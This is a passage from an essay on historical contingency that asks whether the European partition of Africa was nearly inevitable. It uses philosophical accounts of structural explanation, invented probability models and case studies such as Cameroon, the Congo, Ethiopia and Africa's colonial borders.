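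Thalos (1998), in *A modest proposal for interpreting structural explanations*, doubts that this solves the underlying problem. She reads Jackson and Pettit as trying to show how the social sciences can have a legitimate place alongside physics, and argues that their account offers no importantly new treatment of that problem. Historians can probably leave this objection to philosophers, because most of the structural explanations of the partition involve causes even without the flask model.

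The depression that began in 1873, for example, helped cause ministers' decisions and was not just a more abstract description of them, in the way that temperature is a description of moving molecules. Prices fell, some politicians noticed, and some of them then changed their minds about tariffs and colonies. Because the depression worked through people's beliefs, historians can look for evidence of its influence in letters and parliamentary debates. Other conditions, such as the lack of a telegraph, had effects without anyone having to think about them.

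Rivalry is harder to separate from the decisions to annex, because much of it consisted of governments making claims against one another. If the annexations are a historian's only evidence of rivalry, saying that rivalry caused them explains very little. The hostility between France and Germany after 1871 is a better cause to cite because there is evidence for it from outside Africa.

Vague terms can hide this problem. *Should Explanations Omit the Details?* compares two ways of making "cyanide causes death" more general. "Substances in the cyano group cause death" covers more substances, so it is more informative. "Poisons cause death" says less than the original if "poison" means anything that disturbs an organism. "Imperial pressure" would have the same defect if it meant whatever leads states to acquire territory.

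It is also hard to say how general an explanation should be. According to interventionism, an influential theory, a cause explains a result if changing the cause would change the result. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, Franklin-Hall (2016) argues that this theory either gives no grounds for preferring general explanations to detailed ones or implies that the best explanations are nearly empty ones. An empty explanation of the partition would be that conditions in 1880 were of a kind that would make European states divide Africa. This would be true of many different courses of events that led to partition, but nobody would learn anything from it.

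### When the two explanations do compete

Ross (2023) asks what could justify prioritizing either social structure or individual choice in explaining a social outcome. Jackson and Pettit's position suggests that neither deserves priority in every case. One might go further and say that structure explains the partition as a whole, while particular decisions explain the individual annexations.

That step confuses how precisely a historian describes the result with how precisely he describes the cause. The two can vary separately. In the concert example, the result is the conductor's annoyance whether the explanation mentions Bob's cough or just a cough. A broad result can have a specific cause, and a structural condition can help explain a single event. For example, the lack of a telegraph can help explain why an officer acted without orders.

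In the most fragile version of the threshold model, no other power acts unless the first does, so the first power's decision helps explain the total as well as that power's own annexations. If the real partition had been this fragile, a full explanation of why Europe took nearly all of Africa would have to include the person who made that first decision.

Distinguishing between the two questions removes the conflict between "industrial rivalry explains the partition" and "Leopold's persistence explains the Congo Free State". It does not settle whether Leopold was also necessary for the partition as a whole, and historians who favour structural explanations can disagree about that with those who favour particular ones. One might say that the partition would have happened whoever ruled Belgium, and another that there would have been no general scramble without Leopold. These two claims, which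 go further than Foeken and Koponen do, cannot both be true.

### What a structural explanation still has to show

Jackson and Pettit's defence of program explanations allows a structural account of the partition, but whether any particular account is true depends on how other possible courses of events would have ended. Most of the courses with the feature that the account cites must lead to partition. Finding a feature common to all the courses that lead to partition is not enough.

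Suppose, for illustration, that events from 1880 could have taken 100 equally likely courses, and that 80 of them included both fear of tariffs and rivalry between the powers. Suppose also that 40 of those 80, and none of the other 20, ended in a nearly complete partition. The two conditions would then have been necessary for such a partition, but it would have followed only half the time when they were present, so they would not have made it nearly inevitable. If 76 of the 80 ended in partition, the chance would be 95 percent, and the case would look much more like the flask.

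Nobody can count the real alternatives in this way, but historians have some evidence about them. France and Portugal had both made claims at the mouth of the Congo before Leopold won recognition. Those claims are better evidence about what might have happened without him than the state of European industry is. But the survival of Siam and Persia shows that European rivalry did not lead to annexation everywhere.

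## Can uncertain steps add up to a nearly certain outcome?

Uncertain steps can add up to a nearly certain outcome if there are many of them, each is fairly likely in the long run, and they don't all fail for the same reason. So it is consistent to think that every annexation in Africa was contingent and that the partition as a whole was nearly inevitable. Some invented numbers show when both can be true and how easily that can change. They are not estimates of the real chances in 1880, which nobody can measure.

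### Necessity as insensitivity

In *Historical contingency* (1997), the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem calls an outcome necessary to the degree that it is insensitive to initial conditions, and contingent to the degree that it is sensitive to them. Few outcomes are wholly necessary or wholly contingent.

Maar (2014), in *Possible Uses of Counterfactual Thought Experiments in History*, states her definition more formally. Take a cause *C* and a set of circumstances *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ in which it might occur. *C* is a necessary cause of a type of event *E* if the circumstances differ but *C* leads to an event of that type in all of them. It is a contingent cause if the circumstances are similar but *C* leads to very different events. His extreme example of necessity is death, which ends every possible course of a life. The example works only because "death" is a type of event, since people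 die at different ages and of different things.

Events ordinarily differ in how much they depend on who holds office, and Maar compares two essays that illustrate this. Diane Kunz argues that American involvement in the Vietnam War would have been much the same if President Kennedy had lived, because his advisers would have given him the same bad news they gave his successor. Mark Almond argues that the Soviet Union would have lasted longer under a more cynical leader than Mikhail Gorbachev. If both are right, who held office made little difference to the American war but a great deal to the Soviet collapse. Maar admits that both cases are simplifications and involve many variables for which there is no evidence.

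Ben-Menahem's definition separates necessity from causation. Earlier events may completely determine an outcome that is still highly contingent, because slightly different events would have determined a different outcome. Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, pictures the possible courses of history as lines. In a deterministic world each line has only one future, but lines that start close together can spread apart or converge. On this picture, we were bound to end up where we are if most of the possible lines converge there. Ben-Menahem argues in *Causation in Science* that the distinction between determinism and stability also matters in statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the behaviour of a gas or liquid from that of its molecules. Stability here means the same insensitivity to earlier conditions as in the cracked flask example.

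The historian Niall Ferguson, who edited a well-known collection of counterfactual essays, doubts that history is very stable in this way. According to Maar, he thinks that changing any earlier event could make an enormous difference to what follows. But the total result of a process can be stable even when its details are very unstable.

### Forty territories with separate chances

Suppose a continent has 40 territories, each with a 10 percent chance of being annexed every year for 30 years, and the chances are independent, so what happens to one territory doesn't affect any other. In any given year, it would be sensible to bet against the annexation of any particular territory.

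The chance that a territory escapes for one year is 0.9, so the chance that it escapes for all 30 years is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. It therefore falls at some point with probability 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. The probability that exactly *k* territories fall is

C(40, *k*) × 0.958ᵏ × 0.042⁴⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* territories out of 40. On average about 38 fall. The chance that at least 36 do, which is 90 percent of them, is about 97 percent.

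The chance that all 40 territories fall is only about 18 percent. That can happen in just one way, while at least 36 can fall in 102,091 ways, one for each possible set of up to four survivors. Under the model, a few territories will therefore very likely remain independent, but we can't predict which ones.

The sequence is even harder to predict. About half of the territories fall within seven years, but a particular one might fall in the first year or the last. If all 40 fall one at a time, there are about 8 × 10⁴⁷ equally likely orders. Someone who knew all the probabilities could predict the total with confidence but would have almost no chance of predicting the sequence.

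A single accident also has little effect on the total, even when it matters greatly to the people of one territory. If one ruler builds an army so strong that nobody can ever conquer his territory, at least 36 of the other 39 must fall for the total to reach 36. The chance of reaching 36 then drops from 97 percent to about 92 percent.

### Several powers for each territory

This calculation does not depend on who does the annexing. Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, begins with a case in which Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle, and nobody else is waiting to throw, so the bottle would have survived if she had not thrown. If four more people were waiting to throw, Suzy's rock could still be the one that breaks the bottle, but whether the bottle broke would depend much less on her.

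Suppose five powers each have an independent 30 percent chance of taking a given territory at some point in the 30 years. The probability that all five leave it alone is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, so the probability that at least one takes it is about 83 percent. With only four powers, that probability is still about 76 percent. The territory will probably be taken even though each power will probably leave it alone, and removing any one power makes only a modest difference.

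Substitution on this scale would still not produce a nearly complete partition. With an 83 percent chance for each of 40 territories, about 33 would be annexed on average, and the chance of at least 36 annexations is only about 17 percent. To match the 96 percent of the earlier example, each of the five powers would need about a 47 percent chance in every territory.

Even with those higher chances, removing one power from the whole continent lowers the chance of at least 36 annexations from 97 to about 79 percent. This drop is much bigger than the one a single unconquerable ruler causes, because removing a power makes escape easier in all 40 territories. So whether a state enters Africa at all is a different kind of accident from whether one of its officers reaches a particular town first.

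The assumption that the five chances are independent also matters. Bakaiev (2019), in *The (Im)possible Ways of History*, borrows an example from Maar's later work, the six armed assassins who waited for Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo in June 1914. Six assassins made his death more likely than one would have, but all six could have failed. Bakaiev thinks the archduke would have survived if Gavrilo Princip had not been there, since others had already failed and the plot seemed to be over. A failed attempt can also put the target on guard, which lowers the chances of everyone still waiting.

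Powers can likewise all stay out of a territory for a shared reason, such as a belief that it is worthless. If there is a 10 percent chance that such a reason keeps them all out, the chance that one of them takes the territory cannot exceed 90 percent, however many powers there are. Finding out how far real powers could replace one another in Africa requires evidence from particular cases.

### A condition that all forty share

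The 10 percent rate in the first example would itself have had causes. Suppose that it holds only if rivalry between the powers persists, which has a probability of 70 percent, and that otherwise the rate is 1 percent a year. At the lower rate, each territory falls within 30 years with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent. About ten of the 40 then fall on average, and the chance of reaching 36 is negligible. The overall chance of a nearly complete partition is

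0.7 × 97% + 0.3 × 0% ≈ 68%.

A larger continent would make little difference. If 400 territories each had an independent 10 percent chance of falling every year, at least 360 of them would almost certainly fall. With the shared condition, the chance of that many falling would rise only to about 70 percent, the probability that rivalry persists. Separate accidents average out as their number grows, because bad luck for a conqueror in one place tends to offset good luck in another, but this doesn't happen with an accident that affects every territory.

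A shared condition can also make a nearly complete partition more likely. In this example, each territory has a 75 percent chance of falling, taking both possibilities for rivalry together. If each had that chance independently, the total would usually be close to 30, and the chance of at least 36 would be less than 2 percent. With the shared condition, the average is still about 30, but the total is nearly always close to either 38 or 10. Shared conditions make both very high and very low totals more likely. So if historians found that the separate chances in Africa had been modest, the nearly complete partition would be a reason to look for something that raised many of those chances together.

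A milder change in the shared rate would also have a large effect. If the rate is 5 percent a year instead of 10, each territory still has a 79 percent chance of falling, but the chance that at least 36 fall drops from 97 percent to about 5 percent. In Ben-Menahem's terms, the total is very sensitive to anything that changes the rate in every territory, but insensitive to what happens in any one of them.

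A trivial event can still cause a shared change. Maar mentions Winston Churchill's belief that Greece and Turkey could have avoided a war if King Alexander of Greece had not died of a monkey bite. If a similar accident had started a general war in Europe in 1885, it could have affected every territory in Africa. An accident's effect on the total depends mainly on how many steps it influences, and an accident in a capital can influence more steps than one on a frontier. When many actions follow from one order, a mistake in the order affects all of them. This may be partly why *Contingency and history*, an article on robust and fragile paths in human history, identifies the rise of command-and-control institutions as an important source of contingency.

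Direct links between the steps can have a similar effect even if no outside condition changes. In the threshold model, for example, the absence of one power can stop all the powers after it. The calculation for 40 independent territories is therefore an argument about what is possible. To apply its 97 percent to Africa, one would have to show that the important accidents were mostly local.

### The objection that a loose description makes anything inevitable

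A sceptic can object to these examples because almost any outcome will look inevitable if it is described loosely enough. Writing about the First World War, Bakaiev similarly observes that tensions in the Balkans, nationalism and imperialism were likely to cause a war between the European powers at some point, but not necessarily on 28 July 1914. He concludes that the more specifically an event is described, the fewer alternative causes could have brought it about.

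The objection is right that the description matters. In the example with a shared condition, the chance runs from 12 percent to almost 100 percent depending only on what one asks about:

| Outcome | If rivalry persists | If rivalry lapses | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 territory falls | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| At least 20 fall | almost 100% | 0.1% | 70% |
| At least 36 fall | 97% | almost 0% | 68% |
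| At least 38 fall | 76% | almost 0% | 53% |
| All 40 fall | 18% | almost 0% | 12% |

But a very loose description also makes the claim useless as an explanation. At least one territory will almost certainly fall whether or not rivalry persists, so rivalry doesn't explain that outcome. Rivalry does affect whether at least 20 or at least 36 fall. A defender of structural causes who claims only that "Europeans would have expanded somewhere in Africa" is describing a nearly certain outcome that those causes don't explain.

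A description can also be vague about time. If a territory has a 1 percent chance of being annexed each year, it has a 26 percent chance of being annexed within 30 years but a 95 percent chance within 300. Annexation "sooner or later" would therefore be very likely even without rivalry, so a claim about the partition needs an end date as well as a start date.

Whether the colonisation of New Zealand was inevitable depends on how the outcome is described. Britain acquired authority there under the Treaty of Waitangi, which Maori chiefs signed in 1840, and the historian Giselle Byrnes asked what would have happened without it. As Maar reports, she thought it implausible that a country with such rich resources would have escaped every form of outside colonisation. She also thought Britain could not afford an invasion and American or French control was unlikely. In her most probable alternative,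 British settlers kept colonising the areas already under British control and Maori ruled the rest. If she is right, some colonisation was close to inevitable in 1840, but British rule over the whole country was not. A historian who calls "the colonisation of New Zealand" inevitable could mean either outcome.

Biologists have a similar dispute about evolution. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the "tape of life" to the distant past and letting it run again. *A network analysis of early arthropod evolution* quotes him as writing that if each replay strongly resembled the original, then what happened "pretty much had to occur". He expected the replays to differ, and doubted that anything like *Homo sapiens* would evolve again. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression* summarises the opposing view of Simon Conway Morris, who argued that evolution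 does repeat itself because the problems that environments pose have only so many solutions.

The two men partly disagree about how evolution works, but they also describe its results at different levels. *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* treats the many cases where separate plant lineages evolved similar chemistry as evidence that evolution repeats itself. These cases are strong evidence that some traits would return, but weak evidence about whether a particular species would. Similarly, a historian could expect every replay from 1880 to end with most of Africa under European rule, yet expect none of them to produce a border just south of Maradi.

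The best way to avoid loose descriptions is to fix the description before judging the alternatives. Kinzel, a philosopher who studies inevitability claims about science, asks how alternatives are possible, what types are meant, how to assess them, and how much they differ from what actually happened. For Africa, one could call the partition nearly complete if European states claimed at least 90 percent of the land by 1914, not counting spheres of influence with no claim to rule. The prediction would then have clearly failed if a dozen large African states had kept their independence, as Siam did, or if the continent had been divided into the free-trade spheres that Britain and Germany hoped for.

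Historians define the outcome already knowing how the partition ended, so they may choose a threshold of 90 percent because that is roughly what happened. To guard against this, they can check whether the conclusion still holds at 70 or 80 percent, and they can apply the same definition to Asia, where the result was different.

Once the description is fixed, evidence can count for or against the claim. Ben-Menahem defends this position in *If counterfactuals were excluded from historical reasoning* (2016). She accepts that claims about what would have happened are sensitive to the description they use, but holds that they are still objective and that evidence can confirm or disconfirm them. This seems right, though for the partition the evidence will often be too thin to distinguish a 70 percent chance from a 95 percent one.

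### The objection that inevitability depends on the date

Even with a fixed description, the answer depends on the starting date. *Towards a New Theory of Historical Counterfactuals* represents time as a branching tree, in which some possibilities close as time passes. Every event that happens therefore becomes inevitable at some point, even if only just before it happens. A sceptic might conclude that "the partition was inevitable" is trivial if the starting date is late enough and false if it is early enough.

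The answer changes with the date, but it is not arbitrary. A newborn and a woman of 94 have very different chances of reaching 95, and an actuary can be right or wrong about both. Northcott (2026), in *Historical Necessity*, also defines necessity by causal sensitivity and concludes that it is always relative. He also treats it as a property of historical explanations rather than of history itself. One can accept that necessity is relative without accepting that it is a property of explanations, since the newborn's chances do not seem to depend on anybody's explanation.

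Comparing the chance of partition at different dates can show when the important things were decided, because the chance changes most at those dates. In the example with a shared condition, the chance of a nearly complete partition is 68 percent at the start. It rises to 97 percent if it becomes certain early on that rivalry will last, and falls to almost nothing if rivalry collapses. Leopold's later decisions mattered little to the overall outcome if the chance of the real partition was already high in 1875, but they may have mattered a great deal if that chance rose sharply between 1879 and 1885.

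An earlier starting date also makes it harder to take the structural conditions for granted. Kidd (2015) raises this difficulty for the claim that any properly conducted inquiry would reach the same scientific results, because the standards for proper inquiry are products of history. European rivalry was also a product of history, and owed much to the Franco-German war of 1870–71. Suppose that in 1860 there was only an even chance that the powers of 1880 would be rivals of the kind the example requires, and that a nearly complete partition was very unlikely without such rivalry. The chance of partition in 1860 would then have been about 34 percent, half the 68 percent chance in 1880. So the partition could have been likely by 1880 even if it was unlikely in 1860.

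The length of a replay also matters in biology. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* warns that populations may converge on the same solution in the short term but fail to reach the best available one in the longer term. Convergence over one period therefore doesn't guarantee convergence over another.

Choosing a starting date doesn't settle what may vary between replays. In *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), the philosopher John Beatty separates two ideas in Gould's replay. One is unpredictability, which means that random mutations and their order can lead to different results from an identical start. The other is causal dependence, which means that later results depend on which of several possible pasts occurred. An outcome could be predictable from a given start and still depend on the past. For example, with 40 independent territories and a guaranteed rate of 10 percent,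 replays from the same start nearly always end in a nearly complete partition, but starting with a rate of 5 percent nearly always prevents it.

The more changes to the starting point historians allow, the fewer outcomes will count as inevitable. Bouterse takes a middle course between allowing every imaginable change and allowing none, and counts an alternative as historically possible if what we know about the time and place does not rule it out. By that test, a German government that stays out of Africa is a fair alternative for 1884, given Bismarck's record, but a Sokoto army with aircraft is not. A general war in Europe is a harder case, because it was possible throughout the period. A historian who excludes it is claiming only that the partition was nearly inevitable from 1880 if the powers stayed at peace, which is a weaker claim than saying it was nearly inevitable either way.

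## Would someone else have taken what one actor left?

If Germany had not taken the Cameroon coast in July 1884, Britain almost certainly would have, because a British consul was on his way there with treaties for the local rulers to sign. If this kind of substitution was common, no single person or government made much difference to how much of Africa was taken overall. But a rival who came only to beat the first claimant might have stayed away if there had been no first claimant, so a rival's presence does not always show that he would have taken the territory instead.

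### Cameroon, Buganda and Borgu

The Duala kings, who controlled trade on the Cameroon coast, had been writing to Queen Victoria since 1879 to ask for British rule. The British government took years to act. When it sent its consul, Edward Hewett, to make treaties in 1884, it was mainly worried about France. But the German explorer Gustav Nachtigal got there first. Bismarck had sent him down the coast in a gunboat, officially to report on trade. Agents of two German trading firms signed a treaty with the Duala kings on 12 July, and Nachtigal raised the German flag two days later. Hewett arrived on 19 July.

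Britain had decided to send Hewett without knowing what Nachtigal was really going to do, so this is a good case of substitution. If Hewett had arrived a few days earlier, the coast would have become a British protectorate instead of a German one.

A civil war between religious factions began in 1888 in Buganda, on the northern shore of Lake Victoria. King Mwanga asked for help from Frederick Jackson, who was leading a caravan for the Imperial British East Africa Company. Carl Peters came to Jackson's camp while Jackson was away, read his letters, hurried to Buganda and made a treaty with Mwanga early in 1890. Within months, Germany gave up any claim to Buganda in an agreement that also gave it Heligoland, an island in the North Sea. The British officer Frederick Lugard obtained a treaty for the company that December.

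Peters got his treaty with Buganda first, but Britain and Germany settled who would have the kingdom in a bargain in Europe, where Heligoland, an island off the German coast, counted for more than his treaty. The British company already wanted Buganda, and the Germans had a colony to the south, so the kingdom was unlikely to be left alone for long. The company soon ran short of money and prepared to withdraw. After a public campaign in Britain, the government took over from the company and declared a protectorate in 1894.

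Borgu was a group of kingdoms west of the Niger. The Royal Niger Company had a treaty with the ruler of Bussa, whom the British regarded as overlord of the whole country. The French argued that the real overlord was the king of Nikki, so in 1894 the company sent Lugard to Nikki and France sent Captain Henri Decoeur. Lugard obtained a treaty in November, and Decoeur obtained another about two weeks later. Paine and colleagues quote a British official who still insisted in 1896 that a treaty with an overlord covered all his lands. French troops occupied Bussa, and in 1898 the two countries came close to war. They then split Borgu, with Nikki going to France and Bussa to Britain.

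The two expeditions to Nikki are weaker evidence of substitution than Hewett's voyage, because each side was hurrying to beat the other and we can't tell when either would have come on its own. But France had just conquered Dahomey, to the south, and the company held the lower Niger, so both had bases nearby and reasons to move inland. The position of the border through Borgu was highly contingent, much more so than European rule on both sides of it.

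Historians remember these cases because they were close races, so they can't show how many other territories had a second claimant nearby.

### Territories that changed hands

Another test is what happened to Germany's African colonies after its defeat in the First World War. Britain, France, Belgium and South Africa divided them among themselves, and none became independent. This is the closest case to an experiment in removing one power from the whole continent. But by then Germany had conquered and administered these territories, and its enemies had invaded them, so their readiness to take over established colonies in 1919 does not show that they would have founded them in 1884.

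Governments sometimes agreed in advance who would take a territory if its holder gave it up. France had a right of first refusal over Leopold's Congo, and in 1898 Britain and Germany secretly agreed how to divide Angola and Mozambique if Portugal's debts forced it to give them up. Portugal kept both, so the agreement was never tested. Still, it shows that the two governments did not expect a Portuguese withdrawal to leave African rulers in charge.

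A government could also encourage a third party to take land it wanted to keep from a rival. According to Paine and colleagues, Britain supported Italy's early claims to Ethiopia and leased land along the Nile to the Congo Free State, mainly to create buffers against France. If Italy had shown no interest in Ethiopia, Britain would have had a reason to look for another buffer. Such substitutes are hard to count because a government does not need to look for one while the first claimant is willing.

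### Land that only one power wanted

In much of Africa, only one power is known to have wanted the land. The Sahara is the largest example. Britain was content to leave most of the western and central desert to France, whose share of the desert covers more than a tenth of the continent. If no power had claimed that land, that alone would have brought the European total below 90 percent of Africa.

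France claimed the desert largely because it already held land on several sides. Any other power that held both Algeria and Senegal would have had the same reason to join them, and drawing a line across empty country on a map took almost no effort. But if no European power had held both, it is hard to name a government that would have wanted the land between them. The prediction that Europeans would take nearly all of Africa is therefore less secure when measured by area than by population, because very few people lived in the desert.

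The interior of the Congo basin in 1876 is a harder case. Leopold was planning for it when no government was. If he had given up then, the mouth of the river would probably still have been disputed, since Portugal had its old claim and Brazza was already exploring to the north. It is less clear that anyone would have gone a thousand kilometres upstream in the next few years.

By about 1890, other powers were approaching the Congo basin from several sides. Rhodes's British South Africa Company sent an agent to Katanga, in the south, to seek a treaty with its ruler, Msiri, who refused. An expedition working for Leopold took Katanga in 1891. Without Leopold, Rhodes's company would very likely have tried again. France could have expanded from the north-west, Portugal from Angola and Germany from the east. The basin might then have been divided among four or five colonies instead of becoming one,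 and some of it might have stayed independent for another decade or more.

Removing Leopold would have changed the colony's owner, its shape and the date it was taken. It would also have changed how people lived and died there, because the Free State's forced labour regime was exceptionally brutal. It is less likely that the Congo basin would have stayed independent until 1914, but this assumes the other powers would have advanced towards it in the same way without him. That may be wrong, because the rivalry over the Congo helped start their advance.

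Agreements on spheres of influence could also keep a rival out of a territory even when the recognised claimant did nothing there. The chance that a second power would step in was therefore probably highest in the 1880s and early 1890s, before most of these agreements were made. After that, much depended on whether the recognised claimant was able and willing to act.

### Ethiopia and Liberia

Italy, the recognised claimant to Ethiopia, tried to take it, but Emperor Menelik II defeated the Italians at Adwa in 1896. No other power took Italy's place. The European powers had ignored the large territorial claims Menelik made in 1891, but after Adwa he gained a good deal of disputed land in treaties with Italy, Britain and France.

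Ethiopia's victory made conquest look difficult to every power, and France also had reasons to want Ethiopia's friendship. According to Foeken, French planners of an advance to the upper Nile in 1894–98 counted on Ethiopian support against Britain but did not get it. Rivalry among the powers often led to annexation, but here it gave France a reason to leave Ethiopia alone.

Reid, in *Africa's Revolutionary Nineteenth Century and the Idea of the 'Scramble'*, rejects the idea that Ethiopia was simply an oddity. In the mid-nineteenth century, Emperor Tewodros used growing trade with the Red Sea coast to buy firearms and rebuilt a fragmented state by force. His successors had stronger political and cultural foundations to build on than most other African rulers attempting something similar. They expanded Ethiopia, so it took part in the partition of the region as well as escaping it. Tewodros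 had provoked a war with Britain. A British army marched in and defeated him in 1868, but it then went home because Britain did not want to keep the country.

Ethiopia defeated Italy, which Reid describes as weak and disorganised, and Menelik might not have won against Britain or France. But if Ethiopia differed from other reforming states mainly in degree, somewhat better access to guns or a weaker opponent might have kept another two or three independent. That would have mattered enormously to the people who lived in them, but it would have lowered the European share of the continent by only a few percentage points, unless the same conditions had also helped many other states.

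Liberia survived for different reasons. It had no army capable of defeating a European power, and Britain and France both took land on its borders. But each had a reason to keep the other from taking the rest. Liberia's origins also gave it a connection to the United States, which supported it diplomatically and arranged a loan in 1912. Like Ethiopia, Liberia extended its own rule over neighbouring peoples, in its case from settlements on the coast.

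These two survivors are consistent with the claim that a nearly complete partition was nearly inevitable, because that claim allows for a few exceptions, but they are not strong evidence for it. In the invented example of 40 territories, one or two survive on average, but anybody could choose numbers that gave this result. Ethiopia does refute the stronger claim that a second power would always have replaced the first.

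### The late taking of Libya and Morocco

Libya and Morocco were still outside European rule in 1910. Libya consisted of Ottoman provinces, and Morocco had its own sultan. Italy invaded Libya in 1911, and France and Spain divided Morocco into protectorates in 1912.

France, Spain, Britain and Germany all had interests in Morocco, and for years each objected to the others' advances. France overcame this opposition by bargaining. It accepted Italian ambitions in Libya in return for a free hand in Morocco, made a similar deal with Britain over Egypt in 1904, and promised Spain a zone in the north. In 1911, after a crisis that raised fears of war, it gave Germany part of the French Congo.

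In Morocco, rivals delayed annexation by blocking one another, although in the end none of them was committed to keeping the country independent. This fits poorly with the simple assumption that each additional power made a territory more likely to fall. The number of claimants may therefore be a poor guide to when a territory would fall, even if it is a better guide to whether it would eventually fall.

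By 1911, Italy was the only power with a serious plan to take Libya, and it attacked during the Moroccan crisis. No other power was obviously ready to invade if Italy held back, so Libya might have remained Ottoman until the First World War, when the empire's defeat would have left others to decide its future.

The timing matters if a nearly complete partition means 90 percent of Africa by 1914. By their modern areas, Ethiopia and Liberia cover about 4 percent of the continent, and Libya and Morocco about 7 percent. If Europeans had not taken Libya and Morocco either, their share would have been just under 90 percent. Two late decisions could therefore have made the prediction fail at 90 percent, though it would still have held comfortably at 80 percent.

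### African allies and African resistance

African rulers and soldiers could also have chosen differently. Their choices are central to Robinson's theory that conquest required local collaborators. According to Reid, Robinson thought European power was often an illusion.

Foeken accepts that collaboration helps explain how Europeans took so much so quickly, but he argues that wider resistance would only have delayed them, because France took most of its West African territory by force. This argument is weaker than it looks, because France used African soldiers to do it. Reid describes how French administrators built up the *Tirailleurs Sénégalais*, a colonial infantry force, from men displaced by earlier wars and former slaves bought from local chiefs. Leopold's army in the Congo recruited in a similar way, and Italy raised troops in the Eritrean highlands. If resistance had included a general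 refusal to enlist, conquest would have required many more European soldiers, and parliaments were reluctant to pay even for small colonial wars.

A general refusal was unlikely, however, because African states were rivals, and rivalry had also kept Europeans from holding back. A European who failed to find an ally in one state could often find one in a neighbouring one. In the 1870s and 1880s King Kabalega rebuilt the army and government of Bunyoro, Buganda's old enemy. Reid argues that this recovery made Buganda's leaders eager to work with the British. A joint force then defeated Bunyoro and sent Kabalega into exile. If Buganda had refused, Bunyoro would have been an obvious alternative ally for the British, although Kabalega might have demanded a lot in return or turned them down.

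European powers could also replace one African ally with another. One ruler's refusal could save his own state for a while or change which state benefited from European support. To stop the partition, many rulers would have had to refuse at once, despite old quarrels and without knowing what their neighbours would do. The divisions between them made conquest easier across much of the continent.

Reid connects these divisions with the long reorganisation of African trade, warfare and government from about the 1790s to the 1880s, and sees the partition as its culmination. Europeans took part as allies, employers and suppliers of guns, and some African leaders used the Europeans as much as the Europeans used them. He does not claim that using Europeans in this way worked for everyone. German forces in South West Africa carried out a genocide against the Herero and Nama peoples.

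Reid's account explains how small European forces could conquer large territories better than it explains why several governments began trying around 1880. The transformation he describes had by then been going on for most of a century. It also developed differently from place to place, and he accepts that no single theory can apply to the whole continent.

Work on West Africa gives some support to the idea that annexation could follow from opposite African circumstances. In Hopkins's account of the palm oil trade, weakened states drew the British in. Others whom Reid cites thought that African states were often strong enough to manage the change. Gareth Austin argued that Asante, a powerful kingdom in present-day Ghana, did manage it, and that Britain removed it because its independence obstructed free trade. If both accounts are right about different states, neither weakness nor moderate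 strength gave a state much protection. But a historian who had already decided that annexation was inevitable could also fit the same evidence to that view, and Ethiopia shows that enough strength did make a difference.

### Were the borders accidental too?

Paine and colleagues designed their study to test whether Africa's borders are arbitrary, but it is also relevant to whether a territory would have had completely different borders if another power had taken it.

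They divided the continent into 10,341 squares, each half a degree across, or about 55 kilometres at the equator. They used historical atlases and other sources to map 46 African states that had existed before 1850. They then tested whether the borders of 1960 were more likely to run through squares containing a river, a lake or the edge of one of these states.

| Feature of the square | Chance of a border without it | Chance of a border with it |
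|---|---|---|
| Contains one of Africa's 10 longest rivers | 14.2% | 31.3% |
| Contains one of its 10 largest lakes | 14.4% | 50.0% |
| Contains the frontier of an earlier state | 14.2% | 23.8% |
| Lies entirely inside an earlier state | 16.0% | 6.6% |

The figures for African states are adjusted for geography, climate, population and several other differences between squares, but the figures for rivers and lakes are not.

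The researchers also examined the history of all 107 borders and found that African states in their data directly affected 47 of them. Rivers, lakes or watersheds were the main feature of 63 percent of the borders, and straight lines were the main feature of the other 37 percent. Of the 27 borders that lie mostly in desert, 78 percent are mainly straight, compared with 24 percent of the other 80. The researchers admit that judging whether an old frontier "directly affected" a border was subjective, but their main results agree with the separate statistical analysis.

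Rivers and old frontiers were there whichever power arrived, so some features of the map might have reappeared under different owners. In Rwanda, a small test of this idea, the kingdom's old limits influenced its borders under two European owners. Germany pressed for a western border at Lake Kivu and the Ruzizi river, the kingdom's historical limit. When Britain and Belgium divided German East Africa after the war, a line proposed in 1922 cut off Gisaka, an eastern region of Rwanda, to make room for a British railway. The Rwandan ruler Musinga protested, with support from the Belgians and the Catholic Church, and the powers moved the line to the Kagera river, which his allies called the natural frontier.

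Other borders depended on which power held the territory. The Caprivi Strip, a narrow corridor in north-east Namibia, exists because Germany wanted access to the Zambezi. If Britain had taken Namibia along with its neighbours, it would not have had that reason to create the strip. The powers considered reuniting the Ewe people, who had no single state, but left them divided between British and French territory. In the African Economic History Network's *African Borders*, Paine and colleagues also accept that some lines, such as the straight border between Kenya and Tanzania, may have divided people almost at random.

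The statistics also leave much room for accident. Even where a square contains the frontier of an old state, the predicted chance that a modern border runs through it is less than one in four. European negotiators had many more possible frontiers than they used, and which ones became borders depended partly on who claimed the land on each side. The squares are also 55 kilometres across, too large to show why a border passed one town and not the next. The study is stronger evidence that the map was not random than that it would have looked the same if the partition had happened again.

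### Are triggers interchangeable?

The argument from substitution depends on the assumption that if one quarrel, treaty or ambitious officer had been missing, another would have had the same effect. In *Contingency, Catalysts, and International System Change*, Lebow (2000) challenged this kind of assumption, arguing that a suitable trigger does not always turn up once the underlying conditions are in place. His main example is the First World War, whose outbreak historians often explain by treating the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand as a mere occasion. The assassination removed a leading opponent of war in Vienna and changed how leaders in Austria and Germany thought about the risks. Earlier Balkan crises had done neither, and had not led to a general war.

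Details from the political scientist Jack Levy support part of this argument. He thinks a quick Austrian strike on Serbia might have stayed local, because widespread outrage at the murder made a limited response look legitimate. Austria waited a month, and by then much of the sympathy for Austria had gone. A trigger's effect could therefore depend on how people felt about it and how soon someone acted on it.

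Levy also describes a case in which a different event might have had the same effect. Germany's invasion of Belgium persuaded reluctant British ministers to enter the war because it gave them a moral reason to fight, which arguments about the balance of power had not. But Levy thinks the near-defeat of France might also have persuaded them, perhaps later, so he stops short of calling the invasion a necessary condition of British entry.

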